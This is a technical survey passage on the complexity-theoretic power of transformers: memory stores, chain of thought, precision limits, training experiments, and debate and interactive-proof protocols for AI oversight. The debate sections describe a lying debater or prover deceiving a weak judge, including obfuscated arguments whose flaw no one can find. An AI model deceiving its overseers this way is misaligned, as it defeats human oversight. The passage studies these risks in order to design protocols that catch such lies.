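Cook's proof also uses a table, but the entries are pairs of situations. As in the program for two-way pushdown automata, a situation leaves out everything below the top of the stack. It now includes the workspace, so there are 2^(O(S)) situations. A pair (c, d) goes into the table if the machine can get from c to d, ending at the stack height where it started and never going below it.

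The table starts with the pairs (c, c) and grows by combining shorter stretches of computation. If (c, d) is in the table and a step that doesn't change the stack height leads from d to e, (c, e) goes into the table. Suppose instead that the machine adds a symbol to the stack in d and arrives in e, and that (e, f) is also in the table. If the machine can then remove the added symbol and go from f to g, (c, g) goes into the table. When no more pairs can be added, the table shows whether the machine can get from its starting situation to an accepting one.

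This works even if the machine is nondeterministic, because the table records every situation the machine could reach. A machine with a stack therefore can't solve problems outside TIME(2^(O(S))) even if it can guess. Similarly, a recursive model with polynomial context could solve only problems in EXPTIME, even if it could guess and accepted whenever some sequence of guesses led to a yes.

### A language model with a dictionary

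A language model with a fixed maximum context, such as 4,096 tokens, and no other memory is only a finite automaton. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory it could overwrite, a dictionary that stores text under names. The paper showed that together they can simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, without changing the model's weights.

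The dictionary stores one prompt for each state of the machine. Entries named 0, 1, 2 and so on hold the tape, and an entry named i holds the position of the head. In each cycle, a simple program takes the current prompt, inserts the symbol under the head and sends the result to the model. The model returns the symbol to write, the direction to move and the prompt to use next, and the program updates the dictionary.

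If i contains 42, the program looks up entry 42 and puts the symbol stored there into the prompt. The prompt doesn't include the number 42, and the program does the addition when the head moves. The prompt therefore stays short however long the tape gets. It depends only on the state and the symbol, so there are at most 30 cases. Schuurmans only had to check that the model answered each of them correctly.

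The model contributes little here, since a table with 30 rows could replace it. Schuurmans also restricted the program around it to text operations that a finite automaton can perform, so the system is universal only because of the memory.

### From addresses to exponential space

Universality doesn't determine what the system can do with a polynomial context and a store of limited size. If the model itself writes the addresses, they can have polynomially many bits, say p(n), which is enough for 2^(p(n)) cells. An EXPSPACE machine needs no more than that for some polynomial p.

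The model keeps the machine's tape in the store, and its context contains only the machine's state and the address of the head. For each step of the machine, the model:

1. requests the symbol at the head's address;
2. looks up the rule and writes the new symbol to the same address;
3. adds or subtracts 1 to get the next address, and passes it to a fresh context along with the new state.

For example, suppose the machine is in state q with its head at address 0111, where the store contains b. If the rule is to write a, move right and enter state r, the model writes a at 0111, and the next context contains r and 1000. Each step takes O(p(n)) tokens, because the model writes out the address a few times.

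Conversely, a Turing machine with exponential space can keep a copy of the store and the context and recompute every token. A model with a polynomial context and a rewritable store of exponential size therefore solves exactly the problems in EXPSPACE. A model with an exponential window solves the same class of problems but must attend to exponentially many tokens.

The total number of tokens in a run can be doubly exponential. With 10-bit addresses, for example, the store has 1,024 cells, and a machine that uses them to count in binary takes at least 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with 309 digits. If EXPTIME ≠ EXPSPACE, some problems need more than exponentially many tokens, because a Turing machine could simulate any shorter run in exponential time.

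A table of answers can shorten a recursive run but not a run like this one, because the same question can have a different answer each time, depending on what the model has written in the meantime.

### Stores without overwriting or addresses

The model must be able to overwrite the store. Suppose it can write to each of exponentially many cells only once. Between writes the store doesn't change, so a polynomial-size context can take only exponentially many values before it repeats. With at most exponentially many writes, the whole run is at most exponentially long, so the model can solve only problems in EXPTIME. It can solve all of these by logging each step of the machine it simulates and searching the log for the latest write to any cell the machine reads. A recursive model's cache of answers is a write-once store.

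Addresses, however, are not essential. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans et al., 2024) uses a circular queue without addresses, in which the unread part of the model's own text serves as the memory. If this text can be exponentially long, a model with a short window can solve every problem in EXPSPACE, but it has to go through the whole queue to reach a distant cell.

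Zhao and colleagues prove how much slower such access can be. In their task, each of n memory cells contains the number of another cell, and the agent has to follow k of these pointers. An agent that can go directly to any cell by its number needs k reads. An agent whose head moves one cell at a time needs at least 3kn/256 moves on average, if the pointers are random, k is at most n/4 and the agent reads only cells that a pointer has led to. Following 1,000 pointers in a million cells would then take 1,000 reads with direct access, but an average of at least 11.7 million moves with the moving head.

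A store can also save work on problems that can be solved without one. Zhao and colleagues consider two chains of n values, where each value in the second chain also depends on one from the first, in a scrambled order. An agent with room for C blocks in its context and S in the store needs about n²/(C + S) + n model calls, up to a constant factor. For n = 1,000 and C = 10, that is about 100,000 calls without a store, because the agent has to keep recomputing the first chain, and about 2,000 with a store of 1,000 blocks.

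### What this means for agents with files

Yang and colleagues also prove their upper bound for a much larger family, which they call recursive agentic systems. These can combine several models and tools, and a controller decides what to send to each of them and when to start a new copy of itself. In one example, a prover calls a verifier, which can call the prover again on the missing steps. If each running copy of a controller stores at most L symbols, and the tools are not too powerful, the system still solves only problems in TIME(2^(O(L))). Yang and colleagues conclude that the basic recursive model is optimal within this family.

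The proof assumes that tools have no memory, and formally defines each tool as a fixed function from a query to an answer, like a calculator. A file system doesn't fit this definition, because reading the same file before and after a change gives different answers. Counting the files as part of the controller's L symbols would make L exponential, and the theorem would then give only a doubly exponential time bound. So the theorem doesn't show that recursion is optimal for agents that can edit files.

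Many agents can. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), coding agents such as OpenHands keep drafts, terminal state and working files outside the prompt, so they can resume a task without reconstructing everything. If the files could grow exponentially, such an agent could use them as the tape in the construction above. (It could also write an ordinary program and run it in the terminal, in which case the model wouldn't need to do the computation at all.)

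The agent in *Memex(RL)* (2026) archives full records under fixed indices, keeps a short summary with those indices in its context, and can retrieve a record by its index. If it never changes an archived record, the archive is a write-once store, and the agent is limited to problems in EXPTIME.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) combines a store with self-calls. The prompt is a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to inspect it, split it up and call itself on the parts. Yang and colleagues list this system among those with only one level of calls, and they prove that such systems are no more powerful than summarization. The proof holds for the calls alone but doesn't cover the environment's variables, which the model's code can change.

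A rewritable store and an unbounded stack can be more powerful together than either is alone. If we treat an exponential store as the workspace S in Cook's theorem, the system can solve every problem solvable in doubly exponential time, though the stack may have to be doubly exponentially deep.

None of these forms of memory helps a model that writes only polynomially many tokens, and neither does discarding tokens. The larger classes in the following table all depend on much longer runs.

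| Memory, with a polynomial active context | Problems the model can solve | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| context that keeps every token | P | polynomial |
| context that the model can overwrite | PSPACE | up to exponential |
| stack of polynomial depth | PSPACE | up to exponential |
| unbounded stack | EXPTIME | up to doubly exponential, or exponential with cached answers |
| rewritable store of exponential size | EXPSPACE | up to doubly exponential |

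Since PSPACE ≠ EXPSPACE, an exponential store provably lets a model solve problems it could not solve just by overwriting its context. Whether the store can also do more than an unbounded stack depends on whether EXPTIME and EXPSPACE differ.

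## Proofs about debates and interactive proofs with a weak judge

A model that writes only polynomially many tokens can solve only problems in P, but a transcript of that length is enough to settle any question in PSPACE if someone else does the hard computing and the reader only checks the result. The proofs involve a weak judge, limited to polynomial time, and one or two powerful players whom the judge does not trust.

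### One path through the formula

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. To study the idea mathematically, they replaced the human with a polynomial-time program.

In the debate for QBF, Alice claims that the formula is true and Bob claims that it is false. They go through the variables in order, and Alice picks a value for each "there exists" variable while Bob picks one for each "for all" variable. The judge then puts the values into the formula, and Alice wins if it comes out true.

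Take the earlier formula again:

there exists x such that for all y there exists z: (x or y) and (not y or z) and (not x or y or not z).

Alice should pick x = 1. She then gives z the same value Bob picks for y, and all three clauses hold. The judge reads three bits, whereas the recursive model opened 11 contexts to evaluate the same formula. With 50 variables, the judge would read only 50 bits.

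Perfect play gives the right answer because Alice can keep a true formula true until the end. If the next variable is a "there exists" variable, at least one value keeps the formula true, and Alice picks it. If it is a "for all" variable, both values keep the formula true, so Bob cannot make it false. If the formula starts out false, Bob can keep it false in the same way.

The transcript proves much less when the players are weaker. If Alice opens with x = 0, the rest of the formula is false, and Bob can win with y = 0. But if he picks y = 1 by mistake, Alice wins with z = 1.

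Since QBF is complete for PSPACE, every problem in PSPACE has such a debate. No other problems do, because a machine with polynomial space can search the whole game tree. (This is the theorem on alternating polynomial time again, with a player making each choice.)

Some debates look more like an argument. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many of them are in 0–7 and how many are in 8–15. The correct counts are four and two. She says four and three, and Bob challenges the three. She then says that two of those three are in 8–11, which contains only one prime, 11, and Bob challenges the two. After two more rounds, Alice is claiming that 9 is prime, which the judge can check directly. For the numbers below 2ⁿ, such a debate takes n rounds.

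The judge doesn't need to read the whole transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice also writes out the judge's own calculation, gate by gate, and Bob points to a gate she got wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and three of Alice's values, which is about 33 bits for a calculation with a billion gates. The paper assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

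### One prover and a judge with random numbers

Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that a single player can also convince the judge of any true answer to a PSPACE question, if the judge can use random numbers. IP stands for interactive proof, a conversation in which a powerful prover tries to convince a polynomial-time judge. The prover should be able to convince the judge of a true claim, but should have only a small probability of convincing the judge of a false one, however the prover cheats.

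Without randomness, the prover could predict all the judge's questions and write down the whole conversation in advance. That would be an ordinary proof, so the judge could settle only problems in NP.

Shamir's protocol replaces the formula with a polynomial, using 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. A "for all" quantifier multiplies the values at 0 and 1, and a "there exists" quantifier combines them by the rule for "or". The final value is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. But the variables can now also take other values, such as 5 or 10, which lets the judge catch a lie.

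Consider the false formula "there exists y such that for all x, exactly one of x and y is true". The part after the quantifiers becomes

g(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − xy).

The prover falsely claims that the whole formula has the value 1. The judge calculates with remainders modulo a prime, here 101, and checks one variable at a time:

1. The judge asks for F(y), the polynomial that remains after "for all x". The true answer is g(0, y) · g(1, y) = y − y². This is 0 at both y = 0 and y = 1, which would give the lie away. So the prover sends F(y) = y instead.
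2. The judge picks a random value, say y = 5. The prover now has to defend the claim that F(5) = 5. The true value is −20, which is 81 modulo 101.
3. The judge asks for g(x, 5) as a polynomial in x. The true answer is (5 − 4x)(1 − 5x), but its values at 0 and 1 multiply to −20, and the prover needs 5. So the prover sends 5 − 4x, whose values there are 5 and 1.
4. The judge picks x = 10. The prover's polynomial gives 66 modulo 101, but the judge can now calculate g(10, 5) directly and gets 99. The judge rejects the claim.

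The judge accepts only polynomials of degree at most 2 here, and two different ones agree at no more than two points. A false claim therefore goes undetected in each round with probability at most 2/101, and over all rounds the judge accepts it with probability at most about 4%. A larger prime can make this probability arbitrarily small.

Longer formulas need an extra step because each quantifier can double the polynomial's degree in the remaining variables. After 50 quantifiers, the polynomial could have more than a quadrillion coefficients. Since x² = x when x is 0 or 1, the prover can replace every higher power of a variable with the variable itself. The judge checks each replacement in an extra round, and the number of rounds remains polynomial in the formula's length.

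*IP = PSPACE* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000) compares interactive proofs with the two-player game. A judge who picks at random has the same power as a clever opponent. Interactive proofs also cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial space can calculate the best possible prover's chance of success (Katz, *Notes on Complexity Theory*, 2011).

### Checking an answer and finding it

| Who produces the polynomial-length transcript | What it can settle |
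|---|---|
| one model, which works out every step itself | P |
| a prover, for a judge without random numbers | NP |
| a prover and a judge with random numbers | PSPACE |
| two debaters, for a judge without random numbers | PSPACE |

The first row covers what a model can compute alone, while the other rows cover what a weak judge can verify, without counting the players' computation. A transformer with a polynomial chain of thought could judge the formula game, because it only has to evaluate the formula once. But if a model could find perfect moves with polynomially many tokens, it could play both sides and see who wins. It would then solve QBF by itself, and P would equal PSPACE.

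A model that discards old tokens can find perfect debate moves within a polynomial context. It can also play the prover in Shamir's protocol, because the prover's best strategy needs only polynomial space, as Katz notes. But the model may have to write exponentially many tokens before each short message, so debate greatly reduces the judge's work without reducing the players' work.

The main objection to using these theorems for AI systems is that an honest player may need exponential time to tell the truth, and an honest player without that much time may lose to a liar. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

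### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates about computations that may include questions to a human, whom the theory treats as a black box. If the computation takes T steps, the honest player needs O(T log T) time, little more than it takes to do the computation once, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge asks the human only a constant number of questions.

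In one protocol, the midpoint game, Alice states the machine's configuration halfway through the run, Bob says which half contains an error, and they continue with that half until a single step is left. For a computation that takes T steps and uses S cells, the judge needs O(S log T) time.

A second protocol allows cross-examination, in which the judge can question independent copies of the debaters and read only parts of the transcript. Alice writes out the whole run, Bob points to a wrong step, and the judge checks that step. The judge's time falls to O(l log T), where l is the length of a question to the human.

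These guarantees assume that the human always gives the same answer to the same question. If the answers are random, shifting each answer's probability by at most δ must change the probability of a final "yes" by at most Kδ. The judge then asks O(K²) questions and accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate widens this gap. The protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than √T.

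The honest players can finish in polynomial time only if T is polynomial. This limits the method to problems in P, with human answers as an extra input, or to problems in NP if a player already has the solution and only has to defend it. In these cases a patient human could, in principle, check the entire argument. The midpoint game also works for QBF and keeps the judge's time polynomial, but T is then exponential, so the honest players again need exponential time.

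### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of work even when T is polynomial. Splitting a claim into parts and arguing about only one of them takes less work, but a liar can exploit this, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Bob learns from a fast test that she is wrong. Alice then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number, and no known polynomial-time algorithm does that.

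*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities. Alice splits her claim into q subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses the subclaim to discuss next and predicts whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward if his estimates in the next round, or the human's verdict in the last one, support her prediction. If nobody can locate the flaw, Bob spreads his doubt over all the subclaims, and Alice can't show that any particular estimate is far off.

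An honest Alice can win under these conditions:

- The problem has proofs of both "yes" and "no" answers that a machine can check in polynomial time with the human's help.
- Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, for all but a fraction γ of the questions.
- Her argument is ρ-stable, again for all but a fraction γ. This means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

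With d levels of subclaims, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions, whatever Bob does. Even without the last two conditions, for any strategy of Alice's, Bob has one that limits her average payoff to c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the fraction of questions she answers correctly and η is as small as he likes. His strategy is a circuit that can query Alice's strategy and has O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) gates, so q has to stay constant.

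This guarantee holds only on average over the questions, and Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. The main theorem was false under an earlier preprint's definition of stability; the corrected version of July 2026 uses the definition above. The first condition also excludes QBF unless NP = PSPACE.

### Newer protocols and their limits

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable argument. Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob then either shows that her conclusion depends too much on small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues there.

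Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion and that the majority decides. If the majority does not support it, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob will find a false one more than a quarter of the time if he picks one of the 66 at random. If she had claimed only 50 papers, Bob could have objected that a single false claim could decide the matter.

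Over d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so about ρᵈ·log n repetitions make him nearly certain to catch it. This holds for every individual question, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can succeed with substantially fewer than ρᵈ questions to the human.

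The theorem helps little with quantified formulas. At each "for all" variable, Alice may hide a lie under either value, and a Bob who can't solve the formula has to guess which. With 25 such variables, the theorem guarantees him only about one chance in 33 million of finding the lie. An honest Alice would still have to solve all the subformulas.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth, so they return to a single prover. Shamir's method doesn't carry over directly because it needs a formula, and nobody can write human judgment as one. Their protocols therefore need extra structure. If changing a fraction ε of the human's answers never changes the result, the judge needs only about 1/ε questions, provided that a cheating prover has only polynomial time. If a low-degree polynomial describes the human's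 answers, one question is enough. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, so these protocols too are for computations that a prover can carry out.

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's rule and have to learn it from verdicts. In some cases, opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones learn them after a constant number of mistakes. For every constant d above 1, there are also problems that cooperating debaters can learn with d mistakes if every verdict is correct, but on which k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d·k.

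## Whether real models meet the assumptions of the proofs

Most of these theorems concern idealized transformers. Their attention selects exactly the highest-scoring position, their arithmetic gets more precise as the text gets longer, and a theorist has set their weights by hand to simulate one particular machine. Released models use softmax attention, round most numbers to 16 bits or fewer, and get their weights from training. They also have a maximum context length and usually sample their tokens randomly.

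Theorists can drop most of these idealizations, though they often then need longer runs or larger models. They cannot drop the assumption that context length has no maximum, because a model with a maximum context length and no outside memory is a finite automaton.

### Softmax attention

The August 2026 survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta lists an exact match between polynomial chains and P only for averaging hard attention. Softmax makes it harder to simulate a Turing machine, because each token's weight is proportional to e^score. If one token's score is 10 higher than all the others, it gets about 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but only about 2% among a million.

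*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) multiplies all attention scores by the logarithm of the context length. Its transformer simulates a counter machine, so it doesn't need to look up tape cells. A counter machine has a few counters and can add to them, subtract from them and test whether they are zero. The chain of thought records every change to a counter. By averaging over the whole chain, attention finds the fractions of tokens that are increments and decrements, and a counter is above zero exactly when its increments outnumber its decrements.

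This construction has an exponential slowdown because it uses counters as memory. To store a tape of 100 binary cells, a counter has to hold numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, but it changes by only a fixed amount per step. The transformer also needs information about relative positions to read its input. Without that information, a transformer that counts this way cannot even recognize palindromes.

Brösamle and Eckstein avoid the slowdown by letting the model grow slightly with the context. If the best score in a context of n tokens beats every lower score by at least β, the softmax weights differ from the hard-attention weights by at most 2n·e^(−β) in total. Multiplying all scores by a constant increases β, but the constant may have to be huge. In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, the scores of neighboring tape cells near cell 1,000 differ by about 5 × 10⁻¹³, so in a context of 65,536 tokens the constant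 would have to be about 30 trillion. Brösamle and Eckstein instead write positions in binary, which separates the scores enough that a constant of about 180 works.

Softmax and rounding still leave small errors. The vectors in this construction contain only −1, 0 and 1, so an extra feed-forward step can correct any entry that is off by at most a quarter. This doubles the number of layers.

Brösamle and Eckstein also calculated what their theorem implies for a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which has 96 layers. With softmax and rounding, that is enough layers for a context of 65,536 tokens. If the model writes summaries, it can simulate a machine with about 8,000 tape cells for as long as necessary. If it keeps every token, it can simulate about 8,000 steps. The network must also hold the machine's rule table, which limits the machine to about three tapes, 10 symbols and 49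 states. These bounds are loose, and a more compact construction could do better.

### Numerical precision

Most of the proofs let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the context length. This sounds harmless, since going from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles the number of bits. But a released model's number format doesn't grow at all. Brösamle and Eckstein rounded the layer-norm hashes in Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation to standard formats and found cells whose hash matches their left neighbor's better than their own:

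| Number format | Cell that the lookup confuses with its neighbor |
|---|---|
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models | 7 |
| standard 16-bit | 8 |
| 32-bit | 61 |
| 64-bit | 7,875 |

A model that rounds to bfloat16 therefore can't reliably use this method even on a tape of eight cells. Other methods tolerate rounding much better. Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction works in bfloat16 for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, if the model has enough layers.

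Fixed precision also limits how far a transformer can count in a single pass. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so a sum of ones stops growing there; in 32-bit arithmetic, it stops at about 16.8 million. Ahvonen and colleagues use the more general fact that, in any floating-point format, once a sum contains enough copies of a number, adding more doesn't change it. Their encoder–decoder transformers, which have no position information, can determine whether a text contains exactly five a's but not whether it contains more a's than b's. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, constant precision confines a transformer to AC0, the version of TC0 without majority gates, even if it writes a chain of logarithmic length.

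A model can make up for this with a longer chain, writing more tokens per machine step. The attention head in Li and Wang's queue simulation never averages over many tokens, so a constant number of bits is enough. Zhou and Lu's version also works with softmax, so the result that polynomial windows give PSPACE needs neither hard attention nor growing precision.

For a model of fixed size, a construction with logarithmic precision stops working at some context length, and the model then needs a finer number format. At that point, Brösamle and Eckstein's construction needs more layers, which means a new model. Li and Wang's needs only a new position encoding.

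### One set of weights for every program

When a construction simulates a particular Turing machine, its feed-forward network contains that machine's rule table, so a new problem requires new weights. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it. A transformer that simulates a universal machine can therefore keep the same weights and read the description from the prompt.

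Li and Wang point out that their theorem covers this case. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explicitly built such a transformer, with an alphabet of 23 tokens. Every computable function has a prompt, the same for all inputs, that makes this transformer compute it.

The prompt contains a program for a machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction moves a head, writes a bit, halts, or jumps to another instruction if the current cell has a certain value. For example, this program moves right until it finds a 0:

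1. Move right.
2. If the cell contains 1, jump back one instruction.
3. Halt.

If the tape contains 1 1 0 and the head starts on the first cell, the chain of thought is "move right, jump back one, move right, no jump, halt". The transformer finds the next instruction by adding up the steps and jumps so far, much as it adds up the moves of a tape head, and looking up the result in the prompt. A jump over several instructions takes several tokens, because a finite alphabet can't have a separate token for every distance.

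A simple program makes the input look like part of the same record by converting it into the steps of an imaginary run that wrote the input on the tape, followed by a jump back to the first instruction.

This transformer needs O(t) tokens to simulate t steps of a two-tape Turing machine, and O(t log t) for machines with more tapes. It can therefore solve any problem in P, given a suitable prompt and a polynomial-length chain of thought. It still uses hard attention and logarithmic precision.

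In principle, the prompt doesn't need to contain a program. Li and Wang suggest a transformer that runs Leonid Levin's universal search, which tries all programs in parallel and checks their answers. On problems whose solutions are easy to check, this search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor. But that factor is about 2ᴸ if the best program has L bits, which is about 10³⁰ for a program of only 100 bits.

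Released models can also be universal with their trained weights, as Schuurmans showed with Flan-U-PaLM and a dictionary. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* used Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 with a fixed system prompt and always chose the most likely token. The model simulated a universal Lag system, which repeatedly reads the first two symbols of a string, deletes one and appends new symbols at the end. In both cases, however, the model only has to act as a lookup table.

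### A finite automaton with two megabytes

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens. Each token carries log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a full window holds about 16.6 million bits, or roughly 2 megabytes. If the next token depends only on the window, the model has about 10^5,000,000 possible states. Because this number is finite, the model is a finite automaton. No finite automaton can evaluate quantified formulas of every length, or even check whether arbitrarily deep brackets match.

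*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single fixed transformer with finite precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of unbounded length. The earlier simulations work only up to some maximum length. Li and Wang's theorem doesn't contradict this result, because their position encoding changes with the window length, so strictly speaking they use a different transformer for each length.

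The usual reply is that every physical computer is finite. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory is also a finite automaton, with about 2 to the power of 128 billion states. We still say it can sort lists of any length, because a sorting program works for longer lists if the computer has more memory. The theorems about transformers describe the same kind of growth. WINDOW = SPACE, for example, shows that a model needs a window proportional to the number of tape cells, however long the computation runs.

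This reply is less convincing for a language model than for a laptop. Adding memory to a laptop doesn't change its processor or its programs, but extending a model's window may require more layers, more precision or a new position encoding, depending on the construction. Li and Wang's transformer is most like the laptop, but they designed its weights for this purpose, and a trained model may not work as well in a longer window.

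The comparison with a Turing machine does hold when the model has an external store. A Turing machine's control unit is a finite automaton, and the machine is universal because of its tape. Similarly, a fixed model can work with a growing set of files, and the 2 megabytes then limit only how much it can read at once. *Position* (2026) argues that the Turing-completeness of these models relies heavily on context management, which is how the surrounding system selects what the model reads next.

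For many hard problems, time is a tighter limit than 2 megabytes of space. A model that discards old tokens can search through the values of 50 variables in a window of a few thousand tokens, but writing 2⁵⁰ tokens at 1,000 tokens per second would take about 36,000 years.

A complexity class can't describe a single released model, because any finite set of questions can be answered from a lookup table. On formulas of at most 1,000 symbols, the difference between P and PSPACE has no meaning. The proofs are still useful for estimating how many tokens and how much context a method needs at a given input size, and which resource runs out first. No physical computer could hold an exponentially large context window or store except for small inputs. For an input of 300 bits, 2³⁰⁰ cells would be more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

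### Random decoding

A model that draws its tokens at random corresponds to a probabilistic Turing machine. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) defines such a machine as having two rule tables and picking one at random at each step.

*On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a probability distribution over strings. It shows that transformers with a chain of thought and logarithmic precision can simulate any probabilistic Turing machine and give each possible output the right probability, which a model that only answers yes or no doesn't have to do.

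A model that samples its tokens may stop before it reaches the answer. If the token that ends the text always has a probability of at least ε, the model is certain to stop eventually, after at most 1/ε tokens on average. If ε is one in a billion, the average run has at most a billion tokens, far fewer than 2⁵⁰. For longer runs, the probability of stopping must be much smaller, or zero, until the answer is ready. Discarding unlikely tokens before sampling can make it zero.

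Errors also accumulate. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a run of a million tokens has only about a 37% chance of being free of errors. At one in ten million, the chance is about 90%. In the Turing machine simulations, a single wrong token can make everything after it wrong. If each run is still clearly more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote over several independent runs makes the final answer much more reliable.

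Some tasks require random output, such as drawing a solution approximately at random from all the solutions to a problem. For this task, *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) proves a separation, in an idealized setting, between looped transformers and models that write a chain of thought with random decoding.

Random decoding doesn't let a model with a polynomial window solve problems outside PSPACE. Let p(w) be the probability that the model eventually answers "yes" from context w. Then

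p(w) = Σₐ Pr(a | w) · p(wₐ),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens a, and wₐ is the context after the model has written a. This gives one linear equation for each possible context. (The machine first sets p(w) to 0 wherever the model can no longer reach a "yes", so that the equations have only one solution.)

A window of s tokens gives 2^(O(s)) equations, too many to write down in polynomial space. But a machine can solve N such equations in O(log² N) cells, or O(s²) here, by recalculating the coefficients whenever it needs them. Allan Borodin, Stephen Cook and Nicholas Pippenger proved this bound for probabilistic machines in 1983.

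If the model picks its tokens at random, writes only polynomially many of them, and must be right with probability at least 2/3, it can solve exactly the problems in BPP, the randomized counterpart of P. Theorists have long expected BPP to equal P. If it does, random decoding doesn't let the model solve any more problems than deterministic decoding under the same token limit.

The proof of the EXPTIME limit for a model that calls itself relies on a table with one answer per question, but random decoding can give different answers to the same question. The table could store probabilities instead, but a frame that makes several calls multiplies the probabilities of their answers, so the equations are no longer linear. The proof works again if the program around the model uses the same random seed each time the same question comes up.

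## Training experiments on SAT, quantified formulas, puzzles and Go

A proof that some transformer can run a search doesn't show that training will find its weights. Chenxiao Yang and various co-authors tested this by training transformers, most of them tiny, on small search problems. The networks learned to follow the intended search closely, and they did better when the system around them removed or hid finished work. But they learned by imitating step-by-step records that a conventional solver had written, so the experiments don't show that a transformer would discover a search procedure itself.

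### Learning from a solver's records

The researchers run an ordinary program on many problems, record each step as text, and train the network to predict the next token. The same records can be used to train two methods, which differ only in how much earlier text the network can read at each step. The training loss counts only the tokens the network has to write itself, not the answers the surrounding program copies back.

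| Task | Method | Network | Training problems | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT and QBF, 3 to 10 variables | PENCIL | 10.6 million parameters | unlimited random formulas | the same network, keeping every token |
| Einstein's puzzle | PENCIL | 25.2 million | 10,000 for each puzzle size | the same network, keeping every token |
| Sudoku | re-masking diffusion | 1.2 million | 100 puzzles | published scores of other networks |
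| SAT as word puzzles | recursive model | 3 billion, already trained on general text | easy and medium puzzles | larger models with ordinary prompts |
| 4×4 Go | recursive model | 3.2 million | 80,000 positions | the same network with a full chain or with PENCIL |

### When the chain no longer fits

SAT asks whether some assignment of values makes a formula true. For PENCIL, Yang and colleagues used random formulas with 4.3 clauses per variable, close to the ratio at which random formulas are hardest. In the QBF formulas, each variable was equally likely to get "for all" or "there exists". They tested each method on 100 new formulas of each size, with equal numbers of each answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

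| Variables | SAT: no chain | SAT: full chain | SAT: PENCIL | QBF: no chain | QBF: full chain | QBF: PENCIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 51 | 99 | 99 | 68 | 94 | 100 |
| 8 | 51 | 63 | 100 | 69 | 72 | 100 |
| 10 | 51 | 50 | 100 | 66 | 73 | 100 |

With 10 variables, the full chain scores 73% and no chain scores 66%. On 100 formulas, that difference could easily be due to chance.

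The main reason is memory, since every network had a context of 2,048 tokens and the researchers cut off anything longer. With 10 variables, the longest QBF record has 151,661 tokens, compared with 649 for PENCIL, so the full chain did not fit in the context. This confirms that discarding tokens helps when the context is fixed, but not that it makes the search easier to learn.

Another run tested that question more directly, giving both methods enough context and using formulas of three to six variables. PENCIL still reached its best accuracy with less computation in the attention layers. Part of that reduction is automatic, because attention takes less computation on shorter texts.

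Einstein's puzzle describes a row of houses that differ in attributes such as color, nationality and pet. The clues are sentences such as "the green house is immediately to the right of the one who keeps birds", and the question is who owns the fish. The solver rules out impossible combinations and guesses when it gets stuck. After each round, PENCIL replaces the old list of possibilities with the updated one.

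On puzzles with three houses, PENCIL and the full chain of thought both got 99% right. With four houses, PENCIL got 100% and the full chain got 34%. With five, PENCIL got 97% and the full chain got 25%, where guessing would give 20%. PENCIL took about 43 seconds per five-house puzzle.

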